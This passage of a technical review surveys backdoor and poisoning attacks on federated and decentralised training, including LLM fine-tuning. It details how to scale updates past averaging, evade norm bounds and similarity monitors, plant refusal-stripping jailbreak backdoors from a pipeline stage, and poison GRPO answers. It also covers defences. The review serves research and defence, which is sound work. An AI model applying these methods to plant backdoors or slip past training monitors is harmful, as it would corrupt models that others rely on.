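Some of the other rows are hard to reconcile with earlier results. Baruch and colleagues found that "A Little Is Enough" harmed Krum most and plain averaging least, whereas here, with 10% of clients malicious, Krum loses almost no accuracy and averaging loses more than half. FLTrust does much worse than in the tests by Mouri and colleagues, where the same attack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than nine points with twice the share of attackers. The models, numbers of clients and training schedules all differ, so the name of an attack and the percentage of malicious clients aren't enough to predict the damage.

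EnCAgg has an obvious weakness: it filters updates in only two dimensions but averages them in all dimensions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore tested attackers who know the defence, keep their points near the honest group on the plane, and hide the harmful part of the update in the remaining dimensions. Accuracy with EnCAgg was 97.5% when 10% of clients were malicious. When 60% were malicious, it was 94.7%, while the other methods fell to between 70% and 76%. The trusted clients were honest in all these tests. An attacker who compromised one could influence both the radius and the choice of group.

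## Hidden triggers planted through federated learning

A backdoor can leave the joint model's accuracy almost intact, unlike most of the attacks described so far, which lower it. Large networks have enough spare capacity to learn an extra behaviour, and clean test data hardly ever contains the trigger, so the results of ordinary accuracy tests look normal.

The simplest approach is to train on a mix of ordinary and triggered examples and submit the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this works poorly. In their image experiments, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round and sets $\eta=1$, which scales each update by 1/100. A malicious client therefore moves the joint model only 1% of the way towards its own backdoored model, and honest clients' updates soon undo that change.

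### Replacing the joint model

In model replacement, the attacker enlarges the update by the same factor by which averaging shrinks it. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next joint model. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ in the averaging formula and solving for the update of the malicious client, number $m$, gives

$$\tilde L_m^{t+1}-G^t=\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

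The attacker can't see the honest updates in the sum, but they largely cancel once the model has nearly converged. The attacker therefore leaves them out and submits

$$\tilde L_m^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t)$$

Substituting this into the averaging formula shows that, because of the omission, the next joint model is $X$ plus one ordinary step of honest training. Early in training that step is large and can overwrite the backdoor, so the attack works best late in training.

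With 100 clients and $\eta=1$, the factor $n/\eta$ is 100. If a parameter is 0.50 in the joint model and 0.53 in the backdoored one, the attacker submits 3.50, and averaging turns the change of 3.00 back into 0.03.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on a next-word predictor trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, using a scaling factor of 100 in both cases. In the image test, the triggers were a car's racing stripe, its green paint or a striped wall behind it. One malicious client in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Poisoning the data without scaling failed. However, the backdoor test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so it's unclear how well the backdoor would generalise to other cars.

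When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of clients on CIFAR-10 was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, controlling 8 of 80,000 clients was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many clients to match this, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results.

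An attacker who doesn't know $n$ and $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor from round to round and check whether the backdoor works. Factors well below 100 also worked in the word-prediction tests. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), however, factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

The weakness of model replacement is that it needs a very long update. If $X$ is as far from the joint model as an honest client's model is, the submitted update is 100 times as long as an honest one. A server that shrinks every update to at most twice the honest length cuts the submitted update by a factor of 50, and the joint model then moves 2% of the way to $X$.

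### Training a backdoor that fits under the limit

An attacker can get around norm bounding by building the limit into training. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes such a norm-bounded attack for a server that allows updates up to length $M$. The attacker plans to multiply the update by $\beta$, so the backdoored model has to stay within $M/\beta$ of the current joint model. Whenever training moves it further away, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of that region and continues. The multiplied update has length at most $M$, so norm bounding does not change it.

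This doesn't restore the power of the original attack. With 100 clients and $\eta=1$, norm bounding still prevents a malicious client from moving the joint model by more than $M/100$ per round, whatever $\beta$ is. The attacker therefore needs either several rounds or a backdoor that requires only a small parameter change.

Some backdoors require much less change to the model than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the wording of a word-prediction backdoor and found that the length of the scaled update ranged from 26.7 to 89.5. It was shortest when the trigger phrase was rare and the word to be suggested was common. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved that if small changes to an input can fool a model, then under mild conditions a small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. The size of the parameter change is at most the size of the input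 change times a constant that depends on the case.

A server may check more than length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale method covers any check that the attacker knows and can express as a loss:

$$\min_X\;\alpha\,E(X)+(1-\alpha)\,A(X)$$

$E(X)$ measures the backdoored model's errors on both ordinary and triggered examples, and $A(X)$ measures how abnormal the model looks to the server, for example by its distance or angle from the joint model. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on making the model look normal.

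Krum makes the attack easier because it adopts a single update unchanged. The attacker does not need to scale the update, only to submit a backdoored model close to the current joint model. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, Krum was very likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of them. Clipping updates and adding random noise to the average worked better. With 1,000 clients per round, the attacker needed to control about 50 of them to succeed, but settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Median aggregation lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

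### Splitting the trigger among clients

Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. Its trigger is a pattern of several pieces, such as four short bars in a corner of the image. Each malicious client adds only one bar to its training images and relabels them with the target class. At test time, the attacker uses all four. This is meant to make each client's update look less suspicious than one trained on the full trigger, while the joint model combines the effects of all the updates. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by a single attacker using the full trigger.

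That comparison changes two things at once, since DBA splits the trigger and uses four attackers instead of one. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same attackers. They then made this comparison in 875 simulated training runs, most with 100 clients, 10 of whom took part in each round.

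Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning. In a close imitation of one of DBA's original experiments, the split trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who took part once, much as Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers using the full trigger exceeded that single attacker's rate by 22.8 points, and one attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's advantage therefore came from submitting four malicious updates instead of one.

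Splitting the trigger also weakens the signal in each poisoned image, which carries only a quarter of the pattern. According to *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025), distributed attackers therefore need more poisoned examples to keep their success rate, which makes the combined effect easier to notice. In the re-test, small networks often failed to learn the split trigger when malicious clients trained briefly, and longer local training fixed this.

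In effect, the attackers had planted several triggers that each partly worked alone, rather than one that the models learned as a whole. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. None of fifteen papers that had tested attacks or defences against DBA measured the success of single pieces.

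The position of the pieces matters more than the original design allowed for. On CIFAR-10 with a standard image network, after 100 honest rounds, a split trigger trailed the full trigger by 9.6 points when its bars were close together but led by 16.6 points when they were at the four corners of the image. The corner version also better survived Neural Cleanse, a repair method that searches for a pattern that acts as a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. Afterwards, the split trigger still worked 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the full one.

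Splitting the trigger did not help the attack against robust aggregation. On CIFAR-10, split triggers succeeded 3.0% to 8.8% of the time against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, while full triggers succeeded 9.4% to 27.7% of the time. All these experiments used small visual patches, whereas later versions of the attack split other kinds of triggers, such as subgraphs for models trained on graphs.

FCBA, a successor from *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), gives each client a different combination of trigger pieces so that the model also learns how the pieces relate. Four pieces require 14 clients. In the re-test, 14 attackers using these combinations beat 14 using the full trigger by 0.2 to 9.1 points, while increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 added 48.7 to 83.4 points.

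### Backdoors on rare inputs

To plant an edge-case backdoor, the attacker trains the model to give a wrong answer on legitimate but rare inputs, which need no added pattern. Wang and colleagues define a set of edge-case examples as one in which every input $x$ has probability $P_X(x)\le p$ under the overall data distribution, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude inputs that never occur because a defender can detect those more easily.

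In one study, attackers labelled photographs of one airline's planes as trucks, and sevens from a Swedish collection of handwritten digits as ones. Honest clients seldom hold such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. The standard training and test sets contained neither kind of image, so the usual accuracy test can't reveal the error.

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the attack, which differ in what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker replaces a client's local data with a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples and trains normally. A stronger one also controls training and keeps the model within a fixed distance of the joint model, as in the norm-bounded attack. The strongest also scales its update, as in model replacement, while staying within the distance limit.

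Across image, handwriting and text tasks, the attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, including against norm bounding, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. This partly contradicts Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who had found that poisoned data alone was ineffective in federated learning. How much an attack is diluted seems to depend on how much of the honest clients' data conflicts with it, and very little of that data covers edge cases.

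The damage is narrow by design, but it affects particular groups of people, such as those with an unusual handwriting style. A server that filters out unusual updates may also exclude the honest clients whose rare data could correct the error. Inspecting the finished model is not a general solution either, because Wang and colleagues proved that detecting backdoors is computationally hard.

### What happens after the attacker leaves

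A high attack success rate during an attack shows only that the attacker can maintain the backdoor by continuing to submit updates. Durability is how long the backdoor keeps working once the attacker stops and only honest clients train the model. To measure it, researchers must run more training rounds after the last malicious update, but twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no such test.

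Backdoors fade for the same reason that models forget old tasks. Suppose a backdoor depends on one parameter having a high value. Honest clients don't train the model to preserve that value, and if their own task also uses the parameter, any round of training may lower it. The backdoor therefore becomes less likely to survive as training continues.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, define a backdoor's lifespan as the last round in which its accuracy exceeds a threshold:

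$$l=\max\{t:\ \alpha(\theta_t,\hat D)>\kappa\}$$

Here $t$ counts from when the attacker leaves, $\theta_t$ is the joint model at $t$, $\hat D$ is the set of backdoor examples, $\alpha$ is accuracy on them, and $\kappa$ is the threshold, normally 50%.

The timing of the attack and the rarity of the trigger both affect how long a backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in early rounds, when honest updates were large and similar, disappeared quickly, while those planted in later rounds, when honest updates mostly cancelled out, tended to last. Green cars made a less durable trigger than striped walls, possibly because honest clients had more images resembling green cars. In the word predictor, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and each client updated only those for words in its own data, so a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could remain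 almost unchanged.

Backdoors don't always fade steadily; in the image tests, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest training first pushed the model out of the small region where the backdoor worked and later brought it back to a similar one. A single check soon after the attack could therefore underestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

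Neurotoxin is designed to make a backdoor last longer. In most rounds, a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the size of the honest clients' combined update. The attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the joint model's last update and assumes that honest clients will keep changing them. While training on the backdoor examples, the attacker sets the gradient for those parameters to zero, so the backdoor forms in parameters that honest clients seldom change by much.

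Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on ten language and image tasks with between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled one client in each of at least 40 rounds, or about 0.2% to 1% of all updates. The server used norm bounding. On next-word prediction with Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. A Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Neurotoxin also preserved backdoors triggered by a single word, which honest clients' updates almost always erase.

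Lian and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit on images, where their version of Neurotoxin did worse than a plain single attacker. They warn that their version may fall short of the tuned original, partly because it predicts honest updates from the joint model's previous change. But the original paper describes the same method of prediction, so this alone doesn't explain the failure.

How much a backdoor's durability matters depends on how people use the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for even one round, because clients may use the joint model while training continues. If the operator trains for thousands of rounds and releases only the final model, a backdoor that lasts 67 rounds helps only an attacker who was active near the end of training. The operator could also retrain the model on trusted devices before release, which removes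 many ordinary backdoors within a few passes over the data.

### Language models fine-tuned by several organisations

Organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals, can jointly fine-tune a language model, that is, train an existing model further for their own purposes. To save computation, they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed. Each client instead trains a correction $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. In the experiments in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), clients trained about 17 million parameters for LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 6.7 billion.

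These experiments had 10 clients, all taking part in every round. Up to four were malicious, and these poisoned half of their data and slightly enlarged their updates. With plain averaging, five backdoors made LLaMA produce hostile answers to 44% to 92% of triggered prompts but to at most 3% of prompts without the trigger. Attempts to plant a jailbreak, which makes a model answer requests it should refuse, were less selective. LLaMA complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it, so the poisoned data had mostly weakened its refusals in general.

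FedGraph, the proposed defence, looks for clients with similar updates rather than for outliers, because malicious clients pursue the same goal, while honest clients train on different text and so submit more varied updates. The server treats each client as a node in a graph and links two clients if the cosine of the angle between their updates (their cosine similarity) exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. It groups clients with similar numbers and ignores any outside the majority group. In one test, the four malicious clients were all linked to each other, while the six honest ones had no links and therefore had identical numbers.

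On the hostile-answer task, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught about a fifth of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded half of the honest ones. The table shows how attack strength affected the attack's success under plain averaging and how well FedGraph detected it, averaged over the five backdoors.

| Attack setting | Attack success without defence (%) | Malicious clients caught by FedGraph (%) |
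| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of malicious clients' data poisoned | 28.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| 60% | 59.1 | 92.5 |
| 80% | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| One malicious client | 10.0 | 32.0 |
| Two | 15.9 | 85.0 |
| Three | 37.9 | 64.7 |

Heavier poisoning more than doubles attack success but raises detection by only 7.5 points, so an attacker facing FedGraph gains little by poisoning less, although Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between success and stealth. (Their text gives 38.33% for the first success rate, but the individual results average 28.3%.) The number of malicious clients matters more. A lone attacker has no other attackers to resemble and usually escapes detection, but also achieves little. With three attackers, FedGraph detected only 17% of those using one of the backdoors, which then worked about as well as with no defence.

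Model replacement works poorly in this setting. Just doubling the size of the malicious updates made the joint model repeat meaningless text. The main tests scaled the updates by less, but the language models may still have worked poorly. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with the other methods. Working models of this size usually score below 20 on ordinary text, so an operator would probably have noticed a problem without looking for a backdoor.

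In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) also treat unusual consistency as a warning sign. They argue that a backdoor has to keep working for many rounds while honest updates change the model, which pushes malicious clients towards similar and unusually uniform behaviour. Their defence, FeRA, compares how the clients' models internally represent 64 examples held by the server, and separately checks for enlarged updates. Across tests with heterogeneous data, it reduced average backdoor accuracy to about 1.7%.

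An attacker could try to avoid excessive agreement by learning how honest updates vary. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in an untargeted attack called AugMP. The attacker collects honest clients' updates and builds a graph that links parameters according to how similarly they vary across clients. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild this graph. The attacker combines the rebuilt graph with the honest updates to produce a plausible false update, then adjusts it to increase the joint model's errors while limiting its distance from the joint update and its similarity to other clients' updates.

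In tests with five honest and two malicious clients, AugMP made models less accurate at sorting news articles by topic. Accuracy fell by about 10 points for DistilBERT (67 million parameters), 26 for Pythia (160 million) and 5.8 for Qwen2.5 (500 million). The distances and similarities of AugMP's updates were in the same range as those of honest updates. Updates from "A Little Is Enough" stood out because they were too close to the joint update and too similar to the others. AugMP's updates stood out in the same way when Cai and colleagues replaced the learned relations with a construction based on the average honest update.

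AugMP thus hides the kind of agreement that FedGraph is designed to detect, but Cai and colleagues neither tested AugMP against FedGraph nor used it to plant a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the malicious updates would have to teach the model a specific response as well as look varied. AugMP also requires the attacker to know the server's detection thresholds and see individual honest updates, which encrypted connections or secure aggregation would normally hide from other clients.

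## Training language models jointly on untrusted machines

Most of the defences described so far need a server that receives comparable updates from many clients. Projects that train language models on strangers' computers often cannot work that way, because a large model may not fit on one participant's machine and full updates take too long to send over a home internet connection. Some projects give each machine only a few of the model's layers. Others have machines exchange written answers, or swap small trainable add-ons with their neighbours. Each arrangement exposes different parts of the training process to a malicious participant, so the attacks and the checks against them differ.

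### Machines that hold some of the layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In pipeline parallelism, the project splits the stack into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and each machine holds one stage. The first stage converts the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and sends them to the next stage. The last stage predicts the next word. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each machine uses them to adjust its layers.

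In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a public training run of this kind by the company Pluralis. Over 40 days, outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model had seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and let outsiders hold only the middle five.

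Someone who holds a middle stage sees activations but no text, yet can still send false activations or gradients to other machines, or alter the layers in the stage. Robust aggregation doesn't help against false activations, because machines pass them on instead of averaging them. An error introduced early can also grow from stage to stage, until an honest machine further along appears faulty.

Research on these attacks is recent. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) noted that earlier work on this kind of training had considered only machine failures. In 2024, Lu and colleagues published an attack in which a malicious machine flips the signs of its activations and sends noise in place of gradients. The attack is untargeted, and anyone watching the model's loss can see that something is wrong.

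In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor from a middle stage instead. Before joint training, the attacker trains a surrogate model, starting from the same public base model as the project, to answer dangerous requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. This training changes only the layers that the attacker will later hold. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the change that produces the backdoor. During joint training, the attacker adds a small fraction of this change to the stage at intervals until the whole change is in place. The attacker doesn't need to see the project's training data.

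In the experiment, four machines each held a quarter of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and together fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the machine that held the second quarter of the model. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of dangerous prompts without an attack, but to only 6% with the attack and the trigger. It learned the finance task about as well as before, so its loss did not reveal the attack.

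Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of dangerous prompts. When the attacker had added the whole change at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor. One possible reason is that adding the change gradually gives the other stages time to adjust to the altered layers.

The study covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, and it tests no countermeasures. The attacker must know exactly which layers the stage contains, as well as the base model, which participants in such a project normally know. Ersoy and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know how the layers are divided could prepare a change for each possible stage, which would take more work.

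The attacker also held the only copy of the stage. In Pluralis-8B, machines with the same stage regularly average their weights, which would dilute the attacker's change as it does a malicious client's update in federated learning. Machines that have processed more examples have more influence on the average, and each machine counts its own examples.

### Checking the signals between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, also at Pluralis, propose placing trusted verifiers between the stages. After a warm-up period with honest machines only, each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that a stage produces:

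$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average activation across the machines holding that stage at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the running average changes. The verifier also keeps a running average of gradients. It flags a machine whose activations or gradients are unusually far from the running average by any of four distance measures, and adjusts its thresholds so that it rarely flags honest machines. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban, while milder ones count towards a limit of five. When a verifier flags a machine, it also warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't flag honest machines for errors passed on to them.

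The method worked in training runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 machines. It assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that fewer than half of the machines at any other stage are malicious. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses barely affect whether training converges. That is reassuring about attacks meant to disrupt training, but the method might still miss a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted in small steps, because a running average can adjust to slow change.

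The screening that Avraham and colleagues describe for the public run happens mainly when a machine joins. A central service checks that the machine is fast enough, that other machines can reach it, and that it runs an unmodified copy of the training software. The service then issues a signed credential, which other machines verify before they accept a connection. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can exclude participants by refusing to renew theirs.

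The software check matters most for poisoning, because adding a prepared change to a stage requires different software. However, the person the check is meant to constrain owns the machine. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine has joined, the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that it does the work it was admitted to do. The operator monitors for faults such as rising loss, exploding gradients and machines serving the wrong stage, but a carefully designed backdoor need not cause any of these.

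### Machines that exchange written answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a checker rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Writing the answers takes much of the computation, and text is small enough to send over even a slow connection, so this work is easy to divide among strangers' computers.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question. For a mathematics problem, the checker typically gives 1 if the final answer is right and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. Each answer $i$ then gets an advantage:

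$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four answers is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58.

Training applies this single number to every word of the answer. If the right answer opens with an irrelevant sentence, that sentence gets the same 1.73 as the calculation, so the model learns to write it even though the checker never examined it.

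An attacker who writes the whole group can strengthen the effect. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers are correct and contain the injected text, and the rest are deliberate nonsense. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The total push towards the injected text is $p$ times this, or $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. If every answer is correct, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

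In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested four such attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the four machines was malicious, so a quarter of the answers came from the attacker. Each machine updated its own model on the answers from all four. The defences in the table are a check on word probabilities and a second language model acting as a judge.

| What the attacker's answers contained | Effect on honest models without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
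| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% success within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Attack worked for about 50 rounds, then faded |
| Code that loads a library the attacker could control | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

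In the probability check, a machine runs each incoming answer through its own model and rejects the answer if any token (a word or part of one) is not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The check takes little compute, but it only works if all machines have the same model. It failed to catch the false sum, probably because "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" even for a model that usually gets the sum right.

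The judge reads each answer and sets its reward to zero if it finds anything malicious. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted about 4% of answers containing the irrelevant phrase when it reasoned before deciding, compared with 86% when it gave only a verdict. However, it also rejected a quarter of the good answers in a test set when it reasoned, compared with 5% when it did not. A larger judge was not reliably better. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the answers containing the phrase, perhaps because it concentrated on the mathematics.

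Neither defence stopped the long answers, which raise the cost of running the finished model. The attacker produced them by querying the trained model repeatedly and submitting the longest of the highest-reward answers. The model had written every word and the result was correct, so neither defence rejected it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a length limit suited to each task, and publishing the random seeds so that other machines can reproduce each answer exactly. If the project also assigned the seeds, an attacker could no longer generate many answers and pick the longest.

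The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the defences, and one who did might write text that manipulates the judge. Both attacks tested without access to the correct answers still worked, with the attacker using the most common result among several attempts instead. The attacker's share of the answers mattered most when all machines answered the same questions, where the phrase attack failed at very low shares. When each machine chose its own questions and wrote all the answers to them, the false-sum attack lost little strength at lower shares.

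### Screening answers in a public run

The company Prime Intellect used outside machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2* that the untrusted machines only wrote answers, while the company's own computers updated the model. Outsiders therefore never changed the parameters directly.

Each machine had to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal states for every answer. Trusted validators ran answers through the correct model and compared its internal states with the fingerprints. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The validators also looked for answers that stopped suspiciously early and for words that the model was unlikely to have chosen. They rejected any file that failed a check, and the system penalised the machine responsible and removed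 it from the pool.

Most of these checks target participants who want payment for less work, for example by using a smaller model or cutting answers short. They give only partial protection against poisoning. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but a machine can run that model over text from elsewhere. The check for unlikely words looks at the distribution of probabilities over an answer, so it should expose an answer written by a different model. However, a short phrase inserted into thousands of words might not change the distribution enough to be detected. The machines also reported the rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues list one check on these values, that they fall within set bounds, and a false reward of 1 would pass it.

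Two other features of the run bear on the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues. The system assigned questions to each machine by a fixed formula, which removes the choice of questions that the false-sum attack relies on. The reward also included a penalty for missing a requested length:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,\lvert l_{\text{target}}-l\rvert$$

With the run's setting of $\alpha=0.0003$, a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long receives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. Prime Intellect added the penalty to let users choose how long the model reasons, but it also makes needlessly long answers less effective as poison.

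### Machines that swap adapters with their neighbours

Organisations can also fine-tune a model jointly without a central server. Each trains a LoRA adapter, a small correction to a shared base model, and sends it to a few neighbours. Each then averages its own adapter with those it received and continues training. A malicious participant can send a manipulated adapter, which its neighbours average into their own and partly pass on when they next share their adapters.

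Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured this spread among 16 machines with three neighbours each. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger, while the honest machines never trained on a poisoned example. After 24 rounds, the attack succeeded on average 48% to 63% of the time on the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest machine reached 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. The backdoor was already spreading during about the first twelve rounds of that run, but a check of the honest machines would have found nothing.

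Without a server, no machine has access to all the adapters, and comparing only three or four is unreliable. Biswas and colleagues adapted a method that looks for outliers among updates, but it rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Their defence, CHORUS, tests how each adapter behaves.

In the first test, the receiving machine gives the adapter a prompt containing an example in which a request with an arbitrary trigger word is refused. It then asks a harmless question containing the same word. A backdoored adapter is far more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. All machines that received the adapter share their results and reject it if most of them recorded refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

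The second test looks for a memorised sentence. The receivers collect phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's output. For each phrase $y$, a receiver measures how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce $y$ after seeing it as an example answer. This increase, $\Delta$, is the average gain in log-probability per token. The receiver then compares it with the increase for its own adapter:

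$$\text{ratio}(y)=\frac{\Delta(\text{received adapter},y)}{\Delta(\text{own adapter},y)}$$

An adapter that has memorised a sentence already assigns it a high probability, so an example makes little difference. For the attacker's refusal sentence in one run, the increase was about 1.07 for the receivers' adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if any of its ratios is below 0.1. Attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 in the experiments. Most ratios for honest adapters were close to 1, but the lowest was 0.110, only just above the threshold.

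The tests complement each other over time. The first works from the start but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its response and becomes less sensitive to examples. The second needs several rounds to collect phrases. In the main setting, each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. With CHORUS, attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, about the same as with a defence given the attacker's identity. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

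CHORUS increases running time by a factor of 3.0 to 4.1, mostly because of the search for memorised phrases. It also assumes that most of each machine's neighbours are honest. In tests with two or three attackers, Biswas and colleagues placed them so that no honest machine had more than one malicious neighbour.

They also tried an attacker who trained its adapter to pass the first test and knew which trigger words the receivers would use. CHORUS still excluded this attacker by the fifth round. When the receivers checked again in round 15, the adapter passed the first test but failed the second. An attacker who tries to evade the second test could be harder to stop. All the backdoors in the study produced one fixed refusal sentence, which is what the second test looks for. A backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests, like the one planted by Ersoy and colleagues, produces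 neither a fixed sentence nor refusals.

### Open runs that accept updates from anyone

Some open projects do ask every participant to hold the whole model and submit updates, much as in federated learning, except that anyone can register. The first was a 1.2-billion-parameter model by Templar, which paid participants in cryptocurrency. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its screening system, called Gauntlet. A validator applies a participant's update $\Delta$ to the current model $\theta$ and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample $D$ of training data:

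$$\text{score}=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

The factor $\beta$ makes the trial step smaller than a normal training step, which reduces noise. The scores still vary greatly from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank participants, and it keeps a long-term rating.

Each participant also has to train on its own assigned examples. The validator compares how much an update improves the model on these examples and on random ones. An honest update should usually help more on the assigned examples, while a copy of someone else's update should show no consistent difference. Checks that need less compute catch late or malformed updates and participants whose model is out of sync.

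Gauntlet combined the updates of the 15 highest-rated participants in each round, but the validator could score only five participants per round. Most updates therefore entered the model because of the sender's past ratings, and an attacker can earn good ratings by behaving honestly at first. In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can enter the model before the sender's rating falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same magnitude.

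A much larger run in 2026 used the same screening system. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run produced a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with results broadly comparable to those of Llama 2 70B, an older model trained in a data centre. The validator gave a negative score to any participant whose update improved the model more on random data than on the assigned data, and the system scaled updates relative to their median length. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end data-centre processors, which makes registering many fake participants expensive.

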